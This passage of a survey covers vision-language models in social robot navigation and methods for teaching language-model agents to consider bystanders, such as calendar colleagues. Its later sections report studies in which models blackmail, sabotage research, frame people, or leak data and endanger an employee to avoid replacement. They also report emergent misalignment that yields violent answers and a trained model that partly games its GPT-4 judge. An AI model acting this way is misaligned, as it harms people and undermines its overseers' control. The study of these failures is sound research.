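*VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model's output as a cost. A fast object detector checks the camera image for people, doors and gestures. When it finds one, the software sends the image to OpenAI's GPT-4V with the robot's current speed and heading. The model must return a direction (left, straight or right) and a speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop).

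The software converts this answer into a preferred speed v* and turning rate ω*. Each motion the robot could make, with speed v and turning rate ω, then has a social cost of

a·|v − v*| + b·|ω − ω*|

where a and b are weights. A dynamic window planner adds this to its usual costs for obstacles and progress, and picks the motion with the lowest total.

Suppose the robot in the corridor is driving straight at 0.7 metres per second and the model advises it to slow down and go right, which the software converts to 0.5 metres per second and a turn of 0.3 radians per second. With both weights at 1, continuing straight at the same speed adds 0.2 to the cost for speed and 0.3 for turning, a total of 0.5, while following the advice adds nothing. The robot therefore follows the advice unless doing so raises the other costs by more than 0.5, for instance because a trolley is in the way. If the obstacle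 cost is high enough, the robot should avoid collisions even when bad advice makes it behave rudely.

Song and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives, the same planner without the social cost and a policy cloned from SCAND, the recordings of remote-controlled robots in Austin. Seven people took part in each of four encounters and met each robot three times, which gave 21 runs per method. The table shows collisions, including runs where the researchers had to step in, and participants' average ratings out of 5.

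| Encounter | Collisions: cloned | Collisions: planner | Collisions: with GPT-4V | Rating: cloned | Rating: planner | Rating: with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 43% | 29% | 14% | 2.80 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on, person signals "stop" | 67% | 19% | 0% | 2.23 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Intersection | 29% | 19% | 5% | 2.80 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 38% | 38% | 10% | 2.60 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

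The system with GPT-4V succeeded in every run, compared with an average success rate 27 percentage points lower for the plain planner. Nearly all of that gap comes from the "stop" signal, which the plain planner never responded to because it relies on a laser scanner. Collisions fell from an average of 26% to 7%, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

The prompt told GPT-4V to move to the right when passing someone and not to obstruct other people's paths, so an engineer had still written those norms, in English instead of a formula. Song and colleagues say the model also navigates well without such instructions, but they did not include that version in the trials, so it is hard to tell whose norms the robot followed. They also did not test a planner with a keep-right cost like Lu's, which might have closed part of the gap in the head-on encounters.

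GPT-4V took two to three seconds to respond. The robot and the pedestrian in the corridor approach each other at a combined two metres per second, so if the software sends a query when they are ten metres apart, the advice arrives when they are four to six metres apart. That is early enough in an otherwise empty corridor, but not when someone steps out of a doorway.

### Choosing among whole paths

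Advice about the next movement can also be short-sighted. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the model evaluate whole paths instead. A standard search algorithm first finds routes that avoid obstacles and people's positions over the next 2.4 seconds, as forecast by a learned predictor. It sends the routes through different intermediate points so that some include detours, then merges similar ones until three to six remain.

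The software draws these paths on the camera image and numbers them. The model describes each path in a sentence, picks one and gives a reason. The robot keeps moving and replanning in the meantime, so when the answer arrives, the software looks for the current candidate most like the chosen path. A modified version of ORCA steers the robot along that candidate and can have the robot make more than half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision.

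GPT-4o chose well but was too slow to use on a moving robot, so the team had it label 4,851 images from SCAND and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to make the same choices. The smaller model still ran on a server, not on the robot, and the team does not report how long it took to answer.

Fang and colleagues tested a legged robot in four staged scenes: a person cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, two people talking as they walked, two people taking photographs, and several people queuing at a vending machine. They ran their system and five others three times each in every scene. They also marked out a "social zone" in each scene, such as the space between photographer and subject, and measured how long the robot spent in it.

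Their robot never entered a zone. VLM-Social-Nav did almost as well at the ladder, spending 0.7 seconds in the zone around it. ViNT spent 12 seconds in that zone, and a reinforcement-learning policy hit the ladder. In two other scenes, VLM-Social-Nav failed to reach its goal within 90 seconds. In one it stopped and rotated in front of a pedestrian, and in the other it kept turning right until it got stuck.

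The ladder is the best example of what broad training might add. A person standing still on a ladder needs more room than one standing still on the floor, but a penalty based on distance treats them alike. An engineer could write a rule for ladders, but would have to think of them first. Still, the researchers decided where the zones were and what the robot should do, and the people in the scenes did not rate the robot.

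Two further tests suggest that much of the improvement came from the planner. When the team showed the model only the first 1.2 metres of each path, its choices matched VLM-Social-Nav's direction in 33 of 37 cases. The two systems therefore seem to differ more in how far ahead the model can judge than in their norms. When the team asked a model to produce a path itself, it mostly drew a straight line to the goal, regardless of people or obstacles.

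Before building the system, the team asked 54 people to choose among three or four paths drawn on SCAND images. In most images, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths people favoured. This is a lenient test, since two paths picked at random from four would include the most popular one half the time.

### Training on people's explanations

A general model can also learn from people who explain what a robot should do. For *Social-LLaVA*, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) chose about 2,000 scenes from SCAND in which the robot interacts with people. Annotators described what was in view, what the people would probably do next, what the robot should do and why. The team used the resulting 40,000 questions and answers to train LLaVA, an open model with seven billion parameters.

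Fifteen judges then scored the answers to 50 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. For the recommended action, Social-LLaVA averaged 4.19, compared with 3.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.77 for GPT-4V. In one scene, a pillar narrowed a passage while someone approached. Social-LLaVA recommended stopping and giving way, while the other two models recommended driving on, which would have blocked the person.

The judges scored only the model's text, not how the robot drove. On the robot, Payandeh and colleagues used a fixed table to turn the model's sentences into "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right", and they showed only a demonstration, in which the robot avoided interrupting a conversation. They concede that such models confuse left and right, which matters a great deal when the side on which the robot passes depends on a sentence.

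Written explanations also reflect the annotators' habits. *E-SocialNav* (2026), which trains a small model on only 265 images, notes that annotators tend to be conservative. A robot trained on their advice may stop for people who would rather it kept moving.

### Delay and smaller networks

According to Cai and colleagues, vision-language models take a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while a robot among people needs to update its motion about ten times a second. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) gives processing rates for three models, which the table converts into seconds per image. The last column shows how much closer the robot and the pedestrian in the corridor would get in that time.

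| Model | Images per second | Seconds per image | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialNav-MoE (5.7 billion parameters) | 1.709 | 0.6 | 1.2 m |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 4.7 | 9.4 m |
| Claude | 0.087 | 11.5 | 23 m |

Even the smallest model is too slow to control the wheels directly, so most designs leave that to something faster. *LISN* (2025) runs GPT-4o in a slow loop above a planner based on the social force model, though only in simulation. Cai and colleagues consider such layered designs among the most practical. These designs, like Raj and colleagues' combination of a geometric planner and a cloned policy, keep a hand-designed planner for the part of the job it does well.

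*HumAIN* works without a language model. It uses distillation, training a small "student" network to reproduce the internal representation of a larger "teacher" network. The teacher receives camera images, the robot's recent path and the positions of 30 points on each person's body, because how people turn their hips or head can show where they are about to go. The student receives only the images and the goal, and is small enough to run on the robot.

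Both networks learned from about 12,000 SCAND samples. The researchers then compared the student's planned paths with those of a human driver on about 2,000 new samples from another robot. The student's average displacement error over three seconds was 0.58 metres, compared with 0.75 for GNM, a camera-based network that was the best of four rivals. But a student whose teacher was not given the body points had an error of 0.585 metres, less than a centimetre worse, so body language explains little of the advantage. Part of the advantage probably comes from the format of the goal, which the student received as coordinates and three of the rivals received as a picture.

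On a real robot, the student steered left when someone approached diagonally from the right, and right when the person came from the left. The researchers give no success rates or ratings for these trials and say the policy is not yet robust enough for general use.

### Do the models understand the scene?

A model's polite answer is useful only if the model has correctly recognised where people are and which way they are going. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do this, using 60 crowded scenes from SCAND that each last 2.5 seconds and show almost seven people on average. Its 4,968 multiple-choice questions cover where people were, how they moved and how they and the robot were responding to each other. At least five of 153 American participants answered the questions for each scene.

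A model's score is the share of participants who gave the same answer, averaged over all questions. If the model answers that someone is "ahead of" the robot and three out of five people agree, it scores 0.6 on that question. Because people often disagree, someone who always gave the most popular answer would score only 0.74.

| Source of answers | All questions | Position | Movement | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
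| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average participant | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but a few hand-written rules agreed with them more often still. Under these rules, which use each person's estimated position, the robot should avoid anyone whose path crosses the line from the robot to its goal and need not consider anyone else.

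Such a crude rule can score well partly because most people in these scenes had nothing to do with the robot. In 84% of cases, o4-mini answered that the robot was not considering the person, and at least one participant had usually given the same answer. But in 57% of the cases where it answered that the robot was yielding to someone, no participant had given that answer. For GPT-4o, the figure was 85%. These mistakes are hard to see in the average score, as move_base's were on the SCAND drives.

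Errors about position seem to cause some of the social errors. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the participants' answers about position and movement, its score on whether a person was affecting the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Those answers nearly revealed the solution to that question, but the model's score on how the robot was responding to the person also rose, from 0.51 to 0.60. This supports pairing the model with ordinary software that tracks people, as Fang and colleagues do.

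All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Even *E-SocialNav* and *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, both published in 2026, use GPT-4o for comparison, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### Wording and local custom

Small changes to a prompt can affect what the robot does. *Probing Prompt Design* tested how often GPT-4o chose the same action as human annotators on 60 images. With a basic description of the task, it matched them 50% of the time. When the researchers also told it to explain its reasoning and compete against humans, the figure rose to 63%. With "other AI systems" in place of "humans", it was 55%.

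The difference between 50% and 63% is only eight images, so some of it may be chance. A small model that the team had trained for the task varied more, from 27% to 50% depending on the added sentence. None of the added sentences mentions distance, speed or giving way. Nobody can calculate their effect in advance the way an engineer can calculate the effect of the weight on a personal-space cost.

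A passing rule in a prompt is at least as easy to switch as Lu's hallway layer. Song and colleagues point out that an engineer can replace "right" with "left" in one line for a country where people keep left, though they tested only the right-hand version.

If the prompt leaves out a norm, the model relies on its training, which may favour some cultures over others. Later tests with written questions examine whether it does. Further training can also make a model depend on a narrower set of examples. Social-LLaVA, Fang and colleagues' path selector and *HumAIN* all learned from SCAND, and *SocialNav-SUB* took its scenes from it, so much of this work still depends on drives around one city in Texas. Fang and colleagues are based in Singapore, where people tend to pass on the left, but they did not measure which side the robot chose.

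## How language-model agents are taught to consider other people

A language-model agent can inconvenience people without being physically near them. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear Friday afternoon in a calendar that the whole team shares. The afternoon contains a one-to-one with a colleague, a six-person meeting and an interview with a job candidate. The quickest solution is to move all three to the next slots shown as free. The software allows this, and the user gets the afternoon off. But the six-person meeting is now at five on Thursday, when one colleague always leaves to collect a child but has never put that in the calendar, and the candidate has already bought a train ticket for the interview.

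A considerate agent would suggest that the user skip the team meeting, so that the other five people don't have to reschedule. It would propose a few new times to the colleague in the one-to-one, and it would leave the interview alone unless the user confirmed that the change was worth the trouble. It would also tell people what had changed and keep a note of the old times. Like the pedestrian in the corridor, the other attendees never gave the agent an instruction.

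### Other people's welfare in the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a formula for this kind of behaviour. Their agents learn by reinforcement and earn a reward r₁ for each step of their own task. When an agent finishes and leaves the world in a state s′, its last reward becomes

α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

V(s′) is the total reward that someone else can expect from state s′ onwards. The agent does not know exactly what others want, so the sum covers several possible versions of V, each weighted by its probability P(V). γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". When α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else, as the robot in the first section does when λ is zero.

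Suppose the calendar agent estimates a 30% chance that someone has a fixed commitment at five on Thursday, in which case a meeting then would lose that person 60 minutes. Meeting at eleven would bother nobody else, but the user would lose ten minutes. The other person's expected loss at five is 18 minutes, so with α₁ and γ set to 1, the agent chooses eleven if 18·α₂ is more than 10, that is, if α₂ is above about 0.56.

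Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that uses the worst possible V instead of the average. The loss then counts as the full 60 minutes, and an α₂ of 0.17 is enough. Another version counts losses but not gains. Suppose the later meeting would save the colleague half an hour in the other 70% of cases. The colleague would then gain three minutes on average, so an agent using the original formula would choose five o'clock however high α₂ was. If only losses count, the average loss is still 18 minutes. Designers can also reward the agent for leaving others able to do what they could do before, without estimating what that is worth to them.

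The researchers tested the idea in a small grid world where two agents each had to build a box and shared the only key to the factory. With the weight α₂ at zero, the first agent kept the key and the second could not finish. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever α₂ was above 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by eight points and raised the second's by eight. Much office etiquette is like returning the key. A few seconds' effort saves someone else an hour, so the exact weight hardly matters.

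However, an agent that gives one party a high coefficient can harm another. In a second grid world, an agent with a coefficient of 10 for its neighbour gave up 50 points to build a fence around the neighbour's garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

In these experiments, the programmers supplied the other agents' rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would get realistic estimates of what other people want, and note that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. An agent can't look this information up in a team calendar, so developers of language-model agents teach considerateness less directly, usually by combining several methods that have counterparts in robotics.

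| Method | What developers supply | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A text that describes good conduct | Costs with hand-set numbers |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Conversations and records of completed tasks | Behaviour cloning |
| Reward model | Raters' choices between answers | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning | Simulated tasks and a way of scoring them | Deep reinforcement learning in simulated crowds |

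### Written principles

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction for the company's models a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The guidance on side effects is at the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it. Under this guidance, models should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and "minimally disruptive", both to the user and to other people.

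Before a longer task, the model and the user should also agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording these terms in fields such as permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost, which software can enforce. These fields are the specification's closest equivalent to a robot's numerical limits, but they mainly protect the user's money, time and data. A limit on how many colleagues the agent may disturb would have to go in the field for tool constraints or the one for additional details.

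OpenAI also restricts what a model may do on its own initiative. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest how to approach that person but must never message them unasked. The calendar agent would therefore need the user's permission before asking colleagues which times suit them. Models also may not adopt their own goals, so consideration for others limits how a model does its task without giving it a separate aim of helping them. This approach is closer to the version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' reward that counts only losses. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the specification, but none of the listed changes concerns side effects.

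In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but say that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that a model will draw the wrong lesson from a rule it does not understand. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. They therefore explain the reasons for most of what they ask and keep only a few firm prohibitions, such as the ban on assistance with bioweapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

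Askell and colleagues distinguish between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people whose interests it should take into account. When Claude negotiates for a user, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Their examples of the second group are people and AI agents who take part in the conversation. The colleague whose meeting is moved to five o'clock does not take part in the conversation, so Claude would have to rely on the more general instruction to act ethically and avoid harm.

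Both companies recognise that agents can ask for permission too often. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a form of overcaution. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. An agent that consulted six colleagues about every change would get little done, like a robot that freezes in a corridor.

A written principle resembles a hand-set cost in that somebody chose it and anyone can read or amend it. But a model has to interpret a principle, whereas a planner calculates a cost. Mundane's formula gives a robot an exact penalty for any position near a pedestrian, but nobody can calculate how disruptive a meeting at five on Thursday is, or how many minutes of the user's time would justify it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as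 considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, not as a mechanical rule. But a principle of a few words can also cover the candidate's train ticket, which a cost function would ignore unless an engineer had thought of it.

### Training on the text of the rules

A robot's planner applies its cost function every time it chooses a path, but a written principle affects a language model only if it is in the prompt or has shaped the model's training. According to Azar, Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training data and to rank responses.

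OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules without anyone writing or labelling answers by hand. The developers start with a model trained to reason and be helpful, but not trained on safety. They give it requests together with the relevant safety rules and collect its reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the rules filters out the poor ones. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to reason from the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

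In earlier methods, developers used the rules only to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Chen and colleagues' robot learned to keep right in much the same way. The penalty for breaking the rule applied only during training, and the network never received the rule as an input.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained with deliberative alignment, resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o and other models did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. These tests concerned prohibited content, so they are weak evidence about everyday consideration. An agent that moves a meeting to an awkward hour, for example, breaks no safety policy. In its 2026 account, OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It considers deliberative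 alignment helpful but "not a complete solution".

### Learning from example conversations

Fine-tuning on examples is behaviour cloning with words instead of steering commands. Training adjusts the model π to make

−log π(a | s)

as small as possible on average, where s is the conversation so far and a is what the demonstrator did next. If the model gives the demonstrated reply a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22, and if it gives it 10%, the loss is 2.3.

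If half the demonstrators ask colleagues before moving a meeting and half move it without asking, a model fine-tuned with this loss does each about half the time. The squared error used in robot cloning instead blends differing demonstrations into a compromise that no demonstrator chose. The fine-tuned model still can't distinguish the considerate behavior from the other unless something in the examples or its earlier training indicates which is which.

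In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on social skills. They used SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 generated 100 situations, played both characters in each, and scored each character from 0 to 10 on how well it had achieved its goal. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on the high-scoring conversations, and then on its own high-scoring conversations.

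GPT-4 wrote the tasks, provided the demonstrations and judged the results. This is even more circular than Zhou and colleagues' robot experiments, in which ORCA steered both the robot and the pedestrians. On the 14 hardest situations, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 points, almost as many as the 5.89 it gave itself. Human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's widened during training, which suggests that the model was partly learning to produce what GPT-4 rates highly.

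People judged the trained model better than the original at following social rules and maintaining relationships, even though the researchers had selected its training conversations only by how well the characters achieved their goals. Some of this behavior probably came from GPT-4's examples, and some may have been in Mistral-7B already. Before fine-tuning, a language model has trained on many descriptions of how colleagues, friends and strangers treat each other. Robots that learn in a simulator, like Chen and colleagues', have no such background. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen or weaken norms a language model already has more often than it teaches new ones, and developers can't easily tell which has happened.

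Wang and colleagues examined a scenario in which one character wants to injure someone outside the conversation and the other wants to prevent it. When GPT-4 played the first character, it stuck to the plan in 44% of cases, while the model trained only on GPT-4's conversations did so every time. Training on its own conversations lowered that model's rate to 44%. With only nine examples per model, part of the difference may be chance. But the score used to select training conversations measured only whether a character got what it wanted, so harm to the potential victim did not affect it.

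### Fitting a reward to preferences

Developers can also ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model R to predict their choices. The usual loss is

−log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, its score ends up ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the other's. The walkers who chose between two paths in the section on inverse reinforcement learning produced the same number, because both methods assume the same relation between rewards and choices.

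Learned robot navigation and preference training differ in whose choices they learn from. A pedestrian who passes someone at a comfortable distance is part of the encounter, and the path partly reflects what the other person will tolerate. A preference rater usually reads a conversation and judges it as the user would, or as an onlooker. Suppose one answer is "Done, your Friday afternoon is free" and the other asks whether the team meeting can go ahead without the user. If 70% of raters prefer the first, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 higher. A colleague who has to find someone to collect a child because the meeting moved would choose the second, but the training data doesn't include that colleague's preference.

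Robot researchers tend to be better at asking the people their machines affect. Karnan et al. and Jafari et al. collected ratings from the people the robot was driving towards. Language-model researchers usually ask the user, whose equivalent for a delivery robot is the customer waiting for the parcel.

Developers could ask human raters to imagine being the colleague. They could also have a language model rate responses under the same instruction, much as the reward model in deliberative alignment judges answers by written rules. Either kind of rater would still have to guess at commitments not mentioned in the conversation.

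### Practice in simulated conversations

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) continued the work on SOTOPIA with reinforcement learning. They first trained a model to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then let it practise. Each conversation gets a single score at the end, although some messages may have helped and others done harm, so they had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate each message's contribution from 0 to 1. A message rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 8 would receive 4 points.

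They did this for three scores: achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship with the other character, and gaining knowledge. They put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them, then trained a reward model to predict the average from the conversation up to that message. They used squared error instead of the pairwise loss above because the labels were numbers rather than choices.

Judging messages in hindsight made a large difference. With hindsight, the model scored 7.81 out of 10 for achieving its goals in the hard situations. When GPT-4o rated each message without seeing how the conversation ended, the score was 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 from cloning alone. The effect of a remark often becomes clear only later in a conversation. The effect of the calendar agent's actions becomes clear only when the colleague opens the calendar, after the conversation with the user is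 over, so a judge who reads only that conversation can't give the agent any credit or blame for it.

A model rewarded only for its relationship with the other character achieved its goals about as well as one rewarded only for achieving them (7.24 compared with 7.21). It also did much better on the relationship (3.61 compared with 2.49, on a scale from −5 to 5). But these characters can refuse to cooperate, so treating them well helps the model achieve its goals, whereas a colleague whom the agent never consults has no such influence.

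Yu and colleagues argue that their model did not merely learn to score well with its judge, because the improvement held up with five different judges and five conversation partners. Human raters also ranked it highest, but by a small margin. It scored 0.60 higher than the model trained only on goals when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 0.09 higher when people were (5.89 versus 5.80).

Simulated conversations used for training also differ from simulated crowds in who is present. A crowd simulator has to include everyone the robot might bump into, even if the reward does little to protect them. SOTOPIA's conversations have two characters, and anyone else exists only if the description of the situation mentions them. SOTOPIA's score for following social rules could cover the treatment of outsiders, but Yu and colleagues did not include it in the three scores they used. They suggest group settings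 as a next step.

A simulator for the calendar agent would need colleagues with plans of their own, some of which aren't on the calendar. In the version of Alizadeh Alamdari et al.'s reward for agents that act at the same time, the considerate agent receives a share of everyone else's reward at every step. The programmers of a simulated office could calculate that share because they would know how much each colleague had lost. They would still have to decide what an hour of a colleague's time is worth compared with an hour of the user's.

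### What task records leave out

Training examples for agents usually show a task and whether the agent completed it. A record of the calendar task might contain the user's request, three calls to the calendar software and a check that Friday afternoon is empty. The agent passes this check whether it moves the team meeting to eleven or to five o'clock. A model that learns from thousands of such records learns how to free up an afternoon, but not how doing so inconveniences other people.

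SCAND's cameras and laser scanners captured the pedestrians around the robot whether or not the driver paid attention to them, so researchers could later measure how close the robot had come. But if a task record contains only the user's side, researchers can't tell from it how the colleague's evening went.

A fuller record would include other people's calendars before and after the change, and whether those people accepted the new time, declined it or moved the meeting again. An employer's calendar software may already store much of this, but training on it would mean using data about people who never chose to use the agent.

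Test scenarios could fill part of the gap. With its 2026 account of the specification, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a collection meant to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible with a few examples. Disruption to non-users is only one of many points in the specification, so such a collection can test for it in only a few situations.

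## Tests of language-model agents in unfamiliar tasks and cultures

Navigation models did worse on recordings from new places, and a policy trained to imitate drivers in one country would still use that country's passing side in another. Language models can fail in both ways too. Researchers have mostly looked for these failures with puzzles, programming tasks and survey questions. Only a few have measured how agents treat people other than their user.

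### A card game with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on examples (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In one, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model followed directions through a city. It trained on answers such as "north" and "east", then had to answer "left" or "right" when tested. The prompt always stated the current rule.

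The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct steps on the route under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Route, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Route, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved results on the card task only slightly, so most of the difference comes from ability the model lost during fine-tuning. The route figures of 1.3% and 2.5% are far worse than guessing, which suggests the model was still giving compass directions.

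*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of this from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and it chose the correct moves 98% of the time. When the prompt renamed the commands as numbers or letters, its success rate fell to zero. When they kept the renamed commands in the prompt but scored its answers by the old names, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it ignored the command names in the prompt, which had never changed in training.

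Giving the commands different random names in each training example raised success with numbers and letters to about 90%. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised it to 97% or more, compared with 69% to 76% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Models that predict pedestrians' paths had similarly learned to rely on something constant in their training data, and Schöller and colleagues fixed this by rotating each training path by a random angle.

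However, Lin and colleagues got their worked examples from another model that had already learned the same puzzles by reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on 12 other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 33.8 to 43.8, while fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did less well. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each question, and the gap closed when the researchers fine-tuned on as many, about 138,000 in total, including wrong ones. The best mixture of examples beat reinforcement learning, but here too, most of the examples (90%) came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. So a model can learn to generalise from examples, but in these experiments producing good enough examples took trial and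 error.

The length of training also affects how well a model generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics. After one pass through the data, its results in other subjects had barely improved or had worsened. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), likewise suggests that poor generalisation may be due more to unfavourable training conditions than to a built-in limit.

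More important for considerateness, Ren and colleagues also found that while the model got better at science and programming, it became more willing to help with harmful requests, sometimes writing in its reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". The mathematics data contained nothing about harm. An agent's abilities can therefore carry over to new tasks while its good conduct does not, and a developer who measured only the abilities would see an improvement.

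### Teaching the reason for an example

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether a model generalizes better from reasons than from examples. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model working for a company can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The victims never gave the model instructions, so the tests concern people other than the user, though the harm is much worse than that of ordinary inconsiderate behavior, such as scheduling a meeting at a bad time.

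Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values. They deleted those instructions before training the model on the examples, and the rate fell to about 3%.

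A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked just as well, although it looked nothing like the test. The model trained on them also did better than the others in a broader check for misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, like a robot that has learned only one building, had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

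The advice examples were also better written. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of the reason given for a preference more cleanly. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about how an assistant should behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, while the second copy's explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions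 on politics and culture.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, because many sets of weights fit the same recorded walks. Li and colleagues resolved the ambiguity in their work with documents that stated which explanation was right, information that recordings of pedestrians cannot provide.

The method was also tested on a dilemma in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often models chose a harmful action. All the training conversations were simple exchanges without tools.

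| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With up to 80,000 example conversations, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero without the documents, so explanations may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

Li and colleagues then compared three versions of the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, added detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often a model twisted a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The result gives some support to Askell and colleagues' preference for explaining rules,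 but it also shows that adding detailed subrules works better than stating the rules alone.

### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

A model can also generalise in unwanted ways. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of the answers approved of harming people. The team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

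Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had the models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" when trained on insecure code.

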